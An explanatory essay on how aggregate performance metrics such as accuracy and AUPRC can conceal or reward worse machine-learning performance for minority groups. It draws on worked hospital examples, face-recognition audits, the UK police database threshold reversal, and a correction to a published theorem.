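# How aggregate performance metrics in machine learning can disadvantage minority groups

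## How one number decides whose errors count

Machine-learning systems make predictions about cases that nobody has yet checked, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, or whether two photographs show the same face. Developers fit a model to some examples with known outcomes and test it on others, which they have held back as the test set. They usually judge it by an aggregate metric, a single number that summarises performance over every case in the test set. The best known is accuracy, the share of cases that the system gets right. Developers like such numbers because a single measure makes it quick to compare two models and say which is better, as Suresh and Guttag (2019) observe in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*.

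An aggregate metric can be correct and still poorly reflect how a system treats a group of people who share an attribute such as sex, race, age, language or taste. The risk is greatest for a minority group, meaning one with a small share of the test data, whatever its share of the wider population. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example: if a test set holds 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, a system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B has an accuracy of 90%. The obvious check is to report the metric separately for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires this of clinical trials, by race, gender and age.

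Someone would probably notice if a system failed an entire group. The problem is harder to notice when developers compare two plausible systems and the one with the better overall score serves the minority worse.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers give each case a score, often an estimated probability. Someone then sets a threshold, and the system counts any score above it as a yes. Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients with a certain disease and tests a system at one threshold on 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B.

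| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives) | 171 | 14 |
| Ill but not flagged (false negatives) | 9 | 21 |
| Healthy but flagged (false positives) | 36 | 9 |
| Healthy and not flagged (true negatives) | 684 | 56 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a group that has the outcome, which is 20% in A (180 of 900) and 35% in B (35 of 100). The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real positives that the system flags. It is 95% in A (171 of 180) and 40% in B (14 of 35). The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that the system flags, which is 5% in A and about 14% in B. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, which is 83% in A (171 of 207) and 61% in B (14 of 23).

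Accuracy is 95% in group A, 70% in group B and 92.5% overall. Accuracy counts missed illnesses and false alarms together, so two groups can have the same accuracy but quite different errors. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) makes this point about police face recognition. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when the outcome is rare. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a model that always predicts no fatal traffic accident, which is almost always right but useless for judging risk.

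Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the rate of ill patients caught against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ordering. (AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, depends on the base rate.) AUROC describes how the scores order patients and does not depend on the threshold, so a hospital that knows only the AUROC does not know how many ill people the system will miss.

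AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely scores match actual rates. In a calibrated system, about 30% of people with a score of 30% have the outcome. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A system that gave all 1,000 patients in the table a score of 21.5% would be calibrated overall, since 215 of them are ill, but it would not distinguish between any of them. The score would also be slightly too high for group A and much too low for group B, which is why evaluators check calibration within each group.

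### Criteria for comparing groups

Researchers have turned these quantities into formal tests of fairness. One of them, demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The system in the table passes exactly, because it flags 23% of patients in each group (207 of 900 in A and 23 of 100 in B). But it finds 95% of the ill patients in A and only 40% of those in B.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. They add that a perfect predictor fails the criterion whenever base rates differ. If the base rates were 20% in group A and 35% in group B, a perfect test would flag people at those rates and so violate parity.

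Their own proposal conditions on the true outcome. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates, so that, for instance, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. The hospital's system satisfies neither criterion, though a perfect predictor would satisfy both. One way to meet these criteria is to set a separate threshold for each group. When base rates differ, however, a score that is calibrated within each group will generally violate equalized odds.

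A system can also satisfy equalized odds by performing equally badly for every group. One that flags nobody, for example, has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero in every group. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off, without helping the other, is called levelling down, and a metric that measures only the gap scores it the same as an improvement. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths among hospital patients, reports a related case. Reweighting the training data brought false positive rates close to zero across ethnicity, gender and insurance type, but the models then missed many more deaths. The median true positive rate across ethnic groups was about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the baseline and the other methods.

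Unequal rates do not by themselves show that a model is defective. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the best possible predictor for groups that really do differ, as they do where living conditions have left one group in worse health. In most of the situations they analyse, even this predictor has different true and false positive rates in different groups. The exception is when the disease shows itself in the same way in both groups, only the base rate differs, and the model does not use group membership. The 55-point gap in the table is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove that a better model exists.

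### Accuracy as a weighted sum

In the case of two groups, the relation between overall accuracy and group accuracy is

overall accuracy = (A's share × accuracy in A) + (B's share × accuracy in B).

Each additional group adds a term to the formula, and the shares always add up to one. The formula holds because accuracy is a mean over individual cases. AUROC does not split by group in the same way because it is a mean over pairs of positive and negative cases, and some pairs contain a positive from one group and a negative from another.

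Now let the hospital compare the system in the table, model 1, with a rival that has been through the same test.

| | Group A (900) | Group B (100) | Accuracy | Group-balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Model 2 | 93% | 85% | 92.2% | 89% |

A hospital that goes by accuracy will take model 1. Group A gains 2 points from that choice and group B loses 15. Overall accuracy is still higher because the groups' shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so each point A gains offsets nine points B loses. A's 2-point gain is therefore enough to offset an 18-point loss for B, and B loses only 15.

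It is reasonable to defend choosing model 1 on the grounds that accuracy counts every patient once. Model 1 is right about 18 more people in A and 15 fewer in B, a net gain of three, so anyone who thinks the total number of correct diagnoses is what matters should prefer it. But the errors fall very unevenly. Under model 1, a patient in B has a 30% chance of a wrong result instead of 15%, while a patient in A has a 5% chance instead of 7%. The choice also depends on who happened to be in the test set, which has little to do with medicine. Accuracy favours model 1 only if A makes up more than about 88% of the test set. With 880 patients from A and 120 from B, and the same performance in each group, model 2 would have the higher accuracy, at 92.04% compared with 92.0%.

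The group-balanced average, which is the mean of the groups' scores regardless of group size, reverses the ranking, giving model 1 82.5% and model 2 89%. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group for which the system does worst, also reverses it, at 70% for model 1 and 85% for model 2. Neither measure is neutral. The group-balanced average counts one patient in B as much as nine in A, and it magnifies the effect of chance when a group is tiny. If B had ten members, one extra error would lower its accuracy by 10 points and the group-balanced average by 5.

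Weighting the groups equally may not change the choice either. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, discuss a survey in which people chose the fairest of several imaginary skin-cancer detectors. Most chose one with 94% accuracy overall, 89% for women and 99% for men, over one with 91% overall, 90% for women and 92% for men. Both overall figures are already the midpoint of the two groups, so equal weighting changes nothing and the detector with the ten-point gap still scores higher. Worst-group accuracy would favour the other detector by one point. Forde and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the disease. For breast cancer, which is far more common in women, the extra point for women might mean fewer missed cancers overall.

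Weighting by size can also persist after developers have tried to remove it. Balanced accuracy, a standard measure for rare outcomes, averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives so that the more common outcome doesn't dominate. But larger subtypes still dominate within the positives. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical disease with two forms, one of which accounts for 90% of cases. A model detects 95% of cases of the common form and 10% of cases of the rarer one. Its ordinary true positive rate is 86.5%, but it would be 52.5% if the two forms were weighted equally.

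Maxson and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a collection of benchmark data sets. Balanced accuracy on the full test set correlated at 0.946 with balanced accuracy on the largest subtype of positives, but at 0.194 with balanced accuracy on the smallest, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reweighting by the true subtypes brought the two correlations much closer together, to 0.708 and 0.590. They warn against assuming that every small subtype is hard to classify, since some are very easy.

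Size is only one reason a group may count for more. Depending on the metric, other reasons include its base rate, its members' positions in a ranking, the similarity of its tastes to most other people's, and the number of votes its members cast. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that about 30% of the prompts on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, concerned programming and software development.

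### Reporting, choosing and training

How much the weights matter depends on what people do with the number. In the mildest case, they only report it. A hospital that publishes 92.5% gives patients in group B a misleading idea of their chances, and can correct this by publishing two more figures. But someone has to decide to produce those figures. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy, and fairness often came second to model performance, deadlines and missing features.

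Metrics have more influence when developers use them to choose between models or thresholds. A typical project produces many candidates, and developers keep the one that scores best on the validation set, a further set of held-back examples. Forde and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times with identical settings, varying only the random order of the training images. For any one medical finding, AUROC differed by at most 0.023 between the best and worst of the 50 models. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates varied much more, by as much as 0.226 for a single finding. Choosing among these models by AUROC would leave the size of that gap to chance.

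Choosing models by average performance can also harm the worst-served group. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study of how models perform when the mix of groups changes between training and use, cites earlier work in which worst-group accuracy fell by over 20% when developers chose models by average validation accuracy. Avoiding this harm may require little loss of overall performance. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a study of fairness methods for medical images, compared selection by overall AUROC with a rule that takes each group's results into account. Without any change to training, the group-aware rule did significantly better for the worst-served group, with an average rank of about 1.5 against 2.5, and was not significantly worse on overall AUROC.

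Standard training adjusts a model to minimise its training objective, which is the average loss (a numerical penalty for error) over all training examples. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) writes this average as a sum over groups, with each group's average loss multiplied by its share of the training data. The accuracy formula weights groups in the same way, but here the weights determine how much each group's errors count in what the model learns.

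In experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, standard training reached 52% accuracy on the worst-served group. A method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss reached 91% from the same data. When the researchers removed one group from training, reducing its weight to zero, standard training still averaged 85.8% accuracy, with 39% on the worst group.

### What the metric is responsible for

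Plenty of unfairness comes from the data rather than the metric, as when a group is removed from the training set. Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He also adds more examples of women, but this doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ones reflect the same prejudice as the old.

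A badly chosen target can do as much harm as biased labels. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that a widely used US algorithm predicted patients' health-care costs rather than their illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm understated their need, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share of the patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing what the algorithm predicted cut the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Averaging the prediction errors more fairly would not have fixed the problem, because the algorithm would still have been predicting cost.

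Metric-induced unfairness is narrower. One can detect it by changing only the metric, with the data, labels and target held fixed, and checking whether a different model ranks first. With the hospital's two models, it does. In real projects the causes often mix. Scarce data may make a model perform poorly for group B, while the metric determines how little the model's score rises when that performance improves.

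Critics of aggregate metrics make different claims that need different evidence. The easiest to establish is that a metric hides a gap between groups, because this takes only a disaggregated evaluation of one model. For example, an overall score of 92.5% hides a 25-point difference between groups A and B. Showing that a metric gives the higher score to the model with the larger gap takes at least two models. Barocas and colleagues' system with 90% accuracy shows only that a metric can hide a gap, because there is no other model to compare it with. The comparison of models 1 and 2 supports the second claim, because model 1 has both the larger gap and the higher score.

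Test-set results alone cannot show that people were harmed because someone followed the metric. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness depends on what happens to people when an institution acts on a model's predictions, not on the model alone, and that even accurate models can make disparities worse. Harm can also occur without any gap in performance, as when a system's output demeans or stereotypes the people it describes. In the hospital's case, model 1 misses 21 of the 35 ill patients in group B. To show that following the metric harmed these patients, one would have to know that the hospital installed model 1 because of its 92.5% score, that model 2 would have found more of the ill patients in group B, and that those model 1 missed went without treatment they needed.

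## Face recognition and the overall accuracy figure

A gender classifier guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. A face search looks for an unknown person's face in a database of photographs. Both kinds of system have had good overall figures while making far more errors on some groups than on others. Researchers exposed a gap in gender classifiers that the companies' customers could not have seen from an overall accuracy figure. UK police chiefs knew about the gap in face search and raised the threshold for a match to reduce it, but they reversed the change because searches were producing fewer matches.

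### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two standard benchmarks, sets of photographs on which developers tested their systems. Using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological classification of skin types, they found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A system could therefore do badly on darker skin and lose little overall accuracy on either benchmark.

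They then built a more balanced test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it. Three commercial gender classifiers, all of which their makers have since updated, gave these results:

| | Overall accuracy | Error for darker-skinned women | Error for lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
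| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

IBM's classifier was wrong for more than a third of darker-skinned women, on a task where random guessing would be wrong half the time. These women were in about a fifth of the photographs but accounted for about three-fifths of the errors.

IBM's classifier would have been more accurate overall if the test set had included fewer darker-skinned women, even though it would have been just as bad at classifying them. Its error rate on everyone else averaged about 6%. If darker-skinned women had made up 5% of the photographs and nothing else had changed, overall accuracy would have been 92.6% instead of 87.9%. With none at all, it would have been 94%.

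Microsoft's classifier had both the highest overall accuracy and the lowest error rate for darker-skinned women, and IBM's came last on both. A customer who chose by overall accuracy would still have picked the best of the three for darker-skinned women, but would not have learned from that figure that it was wrong about one in five of them. *Gender Shades* therefore shows that overall accuracy can hide a gap between groups, but not that choosing by accuracy leads to the system with the larger gap.

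### The follow-up audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, examined whether publishing the results had made a difference. Within seven months of the first audit, all three named companies had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not closed the gap by making their systems less accurate for other groups.

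The second audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named. Amazon's classifier had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's had rates of 6.60% and 22.50%. These were similar to the rates the first audit had found for the companies it named.

This comparison is only suggestive, because it covers five companies and the ones named were not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, so those two may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies may have planned their updates anyway, or tuned their systems to a test they knew would be repeated. The audit is better evidence that the gap could be fixed. Three companies cut it sharply in well under a year, which would have been impossible if darker-skinned women's faces were inherently too hard to classify.

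The make-up of the test set also affected how much the companies' improvements raised overall accuracy. On a set where darker-skinned women are 21.3% of the photographs, the improvement for them alone raises overall accuracy by 3.8 to 6.5 points. On a set where they are 5%, the same improvement raises it by 0.9 to 1.5 points, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had much less reason to make it.

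### One threshold and unequal false matches

In a face search, a police officer submits a picture, called the probe, of an unknown person. The software compares it with every picture in a reference database, gives each pair a similarity score, and returns the best matches as candidates. Usually it returns only those that score above a threshold, which is the same for every probe.

If the person being searched for is in the database, the software should return that person's picture. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches in which it does. If the person is not in the database, every candidate the software returns is wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold, so a search that returns ten wrong people counts the same as a search that returns one.

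A single threshold produces different error rates for different groups because their scores differ. Suppose the software tends to give higher scores to pictures of two different Black women than to pictures of two different white men. Whatever the threshold, a larger share of the wrong pairs will exceed it among Black women. The software may also miss fewer true matches in that group, since correct pairs may score higher too. Slides by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrate this pattern with two groups searched by the same algorithm.

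Small differences in the false match rate matter because each search involves so many comparisons. In a simple model that NIST uses, a search avoids a false positive only if every comparison with a wrong person scores below the threshold. If each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match, a search of 180,000 pictures has a 1.8% chance of returning the wrong person. If the chance is one in a million, that figure rises to 16.5%. In a database of 19 million pictures, at the same threshold, the two figures would be 85% and almost 100%. The model assumes that all comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, which is not true of real ones, but it shows why a threshold that works for a small database can fail in a large one.

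NIST has tested commercial face recognition algorithms for demographic differences for years. In 2019 it ran searches against 1.6 million US police photographs and found higher false positive rates for African American women. NIST added that not every algorithm showed this disparity, and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. A buyer could therefore reduce the disparity without giving up accuracy by choosing one of those algorithms.

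The latest results in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated on 5 March 2025, concern the simpler task of comparing two photographs. They show how both kinds of error vary by age, sex and race for each algorithm. Missed matches depend heavily on image quality, so better photography can prevent some of them. Most search algorithms work by making many two-photograph comparisons, so the results are relevant to searches too. But a significant minority work differently, and for those only a trial with real searches can measure the differences between groups.

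### The UK police database

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos. Police forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), typically using stills from security cameras, phones or doorbells. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software used for these searches.

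For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory reused a set of pictures from 2022 that had already served to test another company's software for the Metropolitan Police. The set shows 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and includes a background database of about 180,000 police custody pictures. Asian, Black and white women and men each make up about a sixth of the custody pictures. The report describes 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

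With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. The figure was almost identical for every group. Here even a disaggregated evaluation would have found nothing wrong, because it would have broken down the wrong number. The 99.91% covers only people who are in the database, and the trouble was with those who are not:

| | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
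|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True positive identification rate, everyone** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| **False positive identification rate, everyone** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
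| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software comes close to satisfying equal opportunity, because it finds the right person in 98.6% to 99.6% of searches, depending on the group. But it fails equalized odds badly, because the false positive rate ranges from zero for white men to 9.9% for Black women. Breaking the results down by ethnicity or sex alone would have understated the problem, since the rate is 5.5% for all Black people and 3.8% for all women.

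The press reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio, 9.9% to 0.1%, depends on a handful of errors among white women, and the 9.9% is uncertain because it comes from only 60 Black women. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio falls below five, but the difference between the two groups grows to 57 percentage points. The difference between white people and the other two groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

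Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes all the false positives but creates a different gap between groups. The software finds the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use the tool to identify missing and dead people. Separate thresholds for each group might equalize the rates, but someone would first have to guess the sex and ethnicity of the unknown person in the picture.

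False positives mainly affect people whose pictures are in the database, since any of them could be wrongly suspected of a crime. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so who is wrongly matched depends on the mix of probes as well as the software. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.7 if the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. White men would make up 69% of the probes but 29% of the people wrongly ranked first. Asian men would make up 7% of the probes and 27% of those wrongly ranked first, and Black women 1% and 9%.

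The same exercise shows how much the overall rate depends on who is in the test. With equal numbers of probes from each group, 34% of searches for people not in the database would return a false match. With the arrest mix, the rate would be 13%, because most of the probes would show white men, for whom the software makes the fewest errors. A police force that monitored only its overall rate would see 13%, even though the rate for Black women would still be 72%.

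### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, describes the response using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered an increase in the threshold, to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The order was dropped the following month, after forces complained that the system was producing fewer "investigative leads". According to the documents, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

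The percentage counts right and wrong matches alike, so that drop may be less serious than it looks. Lowering a threshold can only add candidates, so anyone who judges thresholds by the share of searches that return someone will always prefer a lower one, and would get a perfect score of 100% with no threshold at all. Because false matches were more common among Black and Asian people and women, the setting with the larger gap between groups also scored higher.

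The forces may still have lost many useful leads. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, and on them a threshold of 0.85 still found the right person in 97.4% of searches, compared with 99.8% at 0.7. Security-camera stills are often much worse, so correct matches may score lower and a high threshold may discard more of them. The 56% and 14% figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, which is what the forces needed to know. Neither the council nor the Home Office would say which threshold was in use when the story appeared.

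The Home Office and the police replied that people, not software, make the decisions. A trained operator looks at every potential match, an investigating officer reviews it, and both are supposed to seek other evidence before acting. The Home Office said that these safeguards had always been in place, and that the police had reissued their guidance and were confident the safeguards protected the public from the bias. The laboratory had tested only the software, so its results don't show whether the safeguards work. Human review could remove many false matches, but reviewers would have to be good at telling apart people who look alike, and they would have more false matches to reject in some groups than in others.

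Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether face recognition is useful only to people who will accept its biases. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but the number of innocent people whom officers had questioned was unknown.

This case is unusual because there is evidence about the decision as well as the software. *Gender Shades* did not show that any customer had chosen a classifier for its overall accuracy. Here the documents link a fall in an overall count to the decision to restore a setting known to be biased. They do not show what happened to any individual as a result.

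### Inspections and new rules in 2026

The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the problem only the week before. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The government asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone.

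The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage, lists weaknesses in the human checks. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a few cases officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

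These findings weaken the argument that human review makes the bias harmless, but they do not show how often review fails or whether it fails more often for some groups. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to using the technology ethically, proportionately and responsibly.

Replacing the software may do more than adjusting its threshold. The police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has bought a different algorithm and first expected to introduce it in 2026. Forces will now be able to adopt it from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

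In that announcement the Home Office calls the new algorithm "without bias", a stronger claim than it made a year earlier. Its 2025 summary said that police could use the algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance, and a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it had "no statistically significant bias". Finding no significant difference in a test is much weaker than showing that there is no bias. Even the old software showed no statistically significant differences in false positives at a threshold of 0.85. A fair comparison would also need to show how many correct matches each algorithm finds at such a setting, on pictures like those the police use.

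The government also plans to create a watchdog that could seek court orders against police forces that break the rules, and to require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026, and the committee's *New inquiry* (2026) mentions concerns about bias in face recognition.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

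The European Union's AI Act treats systems that identify people remotely from their faces as high-risk, including those police use to search recorded images. Providers must tell the organisations that use such a system how accurate it is and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for the specific groups on whom they will use it. They must also record accuracy for those groups, alongside the expected overall accuracy, in the technical documentation they keep for regulators.

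The Act itself does not specify which measure of accuracy to break down by group. A provider of software like the UK's could truthfully report that the software ranks the right person first 99.9% of the time in every group, and leave out false positives. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

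## A metric that favours groups with more positive cases

The laboratory that tested the UK's face search software reported errors at several possible thresholds. Developers who do not know what threshold a system will use often want one number that covers all of them. One option is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Another is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Many researchers advise using AUPRC when positives are rare, as they are in fraud detection and most medical screening.

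McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this advice is wrong as a general rule, and that AUPRC favours improvements for groups with a high base rate over improvements for groups with a low one. A group's share of the test set does not directly affect this, so a large group can lose out to a small one. One of their three theorems is false as stated and another proves less than it appears to, but the effect they describe does occur, at least in simulations.

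### The case for AUPRC

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a test finds 80 of them while raising 495 false alarms. The false positive rate is only 5%, because 9,900 patients are healthy. But precision is 14%, so about six in seven alarms are false. AUROC depends on the false positive rate, so it can look good even when most alarms are false. For this reason, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, says the precision-recall curve is often preferable when one outcome is much rarer than the other. *VAE-Inf* (2026) likewise recommends the area under that curve in such cases, and credits the recommendation to a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier.

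Some researchers choose their models this way. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a search for a rare heart condition in data with 471 negatives for every positive. Its main metric for choosing models was average precision, the usual way to calculate AUPRC, because it is sensitive to the top of the ranked list, where a screening tool operates.

The choice of metric often changes which model ranks first. In *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 48 biomedical data sets, the model with the highest AUROC differed from the model with the highest AUPRC on 19 of them. This was more common in data sets where one outcome was much rarer than the other.

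Papers that recommend AUPRC often say that it focuses on the "minority class". This term can mislead because it refers to the rarer outcome, not to a minority group of people, most of whom may not have that outcome. A metric that gives more weight to rare positives can still give little weight to a group that has few of them.

### How the two areas count false positives

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each positive case when cases are ranked from highest score to lowest. Suppose a model ranks ten cases and the positives come 2nd, 3rd and 10th. Precision is 1/2 at the first positive, 2/3 at the second and 3/10 at the third, so average precision is 0.489. AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive ranks higher. The three positives and seven negatives form 21 pairs, and the positive ranks higher in 12 of them, so AUROC is 0.571.

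McDermott and colleagues' Theorem 1 writes both areas in terms of the false positive rate:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of cases that are negative) × average of [FPR(t) ÷ share of cases scored above t]

Here FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and both averages are taken with the threshold set at each positive's score in turn, so each rate is the share of negatives that rank above that positive. AUROC averages these rates directly, while AUPRC first divides each one by the share of all cases that the model would flag at that threshold. In a short list, this share has to include the positive at the threshold itself. The share of negatives in the data is the same for every model tested on it, so it cannot affect which model scores higher.

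In the list of ten, one of the seven negatives ranks above the first positive. With the threshold set at that positive's score, the false positive rate is 1/7 and the model flags two of the ten cases. AUPRC divides the false positive rate by the share of cases flagged, here 0.2, which multiplies it by five. At the last positive's score the model flags everyone, so the rate is divided by 1 and stays the same. False positives near the top of the list therefore lower AUPRC more than those further down.

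### Which ranking mistakes are worth fixing

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative case ranked immediately above a positive one. Swapping the two fixes it. They show in Theorem 2 that fixing any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but fixing a higher-scored mistake always raises AUPRC by more than fixing a lower-scored one.

The list of ten has two mistakes. Moving the first positive from 2nd place to 1st adds 0.167 to average precision. Moving the last positive from 10th to 9th adds 0.011, or one-fifteenth as much. Each change puts one more pair in the right order and so raises AUROC by 1/21 (0.048).

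Now suppose the top four cases belong to one group and the bottom six to another. The first group has two positives among four cases, a base rate of 50%. The second has one among six, or 17%. The table shows how changing the ranking affects each metric, overall and within each group.

| | Average precision | AUROC | AUROC in the high-rate group | AUROC in the low-rate group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
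| Original ranking | 0.489 | 0.571 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First positive moves from 2nd to 1st | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Last positive moves from 10th to 9th | 0.500 | 0.619 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Last positive moves from 10th to 5th | 0.589 | 0.810 | 0.50 | 1 |

The model in the last row ranks the low-rate group perfectly, whereas the original model ranked that group's only positive below all its negatives. Average precision is still higher for the model in the second row, which swaps two people in the high-rate group and does not improve the ranking within the low-rate group. A developer who chose by AUROC would pick the model in the last row.

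The low-rate group in this example is disadvantaged even though it is the larger one, with six of the ten cases. A small group with a high base rate may benefit from AUPRC. In the earlier hospital example, the minority had a base rate of 35% and the majority 20%. If the minority patients' scores were correspondingly higher, AUPRC would tend to favour them.

### An error in Theorem 2

The second part of Theorem 2 is not always true. The following check does not come from the paper, but anyone can repeat it by hand. Suppose the k-th positive from the top is at rank r, with a negative just above it. Precision at that positive is k/r. Swapping the two raises it to k/(r − 1) and leaves precision at every other positive unchanged. Average precision therefore gains

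k ÷ [r(r − 1)], divided by the number of positives.

A mistake lower in the list has a larger r, which reduces the gain from fixing it, but also a larger k, which increases the gain. In a list with positives at ranks 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11 and negatives everywhere else, the upper mistake is at ranks 4 and 5, where k is 1 and the gain is 1/20 divided by 6, or 0.0083. The lower mistake is at ranks 10 and 11, where k is 6 and the gain is 6/110 divided by 6, or 0.0091. Fixing the lower mistake raises average precision more, although Theorem 2 implies the opposite.

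The error is in the proof in Appendix E. McDermott and colleagues correctly note that a swap removes one false positive at the threshold. They then weight that false positive by the share of cases above the threshold, as though the swap did not change this share. But the positive has moved up a place, so its threshold has moved with it, and the model now flags one fewer case there. The remaining false positives are therefore a larger fraction of the flagged cases, which cancels part of the gain. If the share were fixed, the gains would be 1/5 and 1/11, each divided by 6, and correcting the upper mistake would always give the larger gain.

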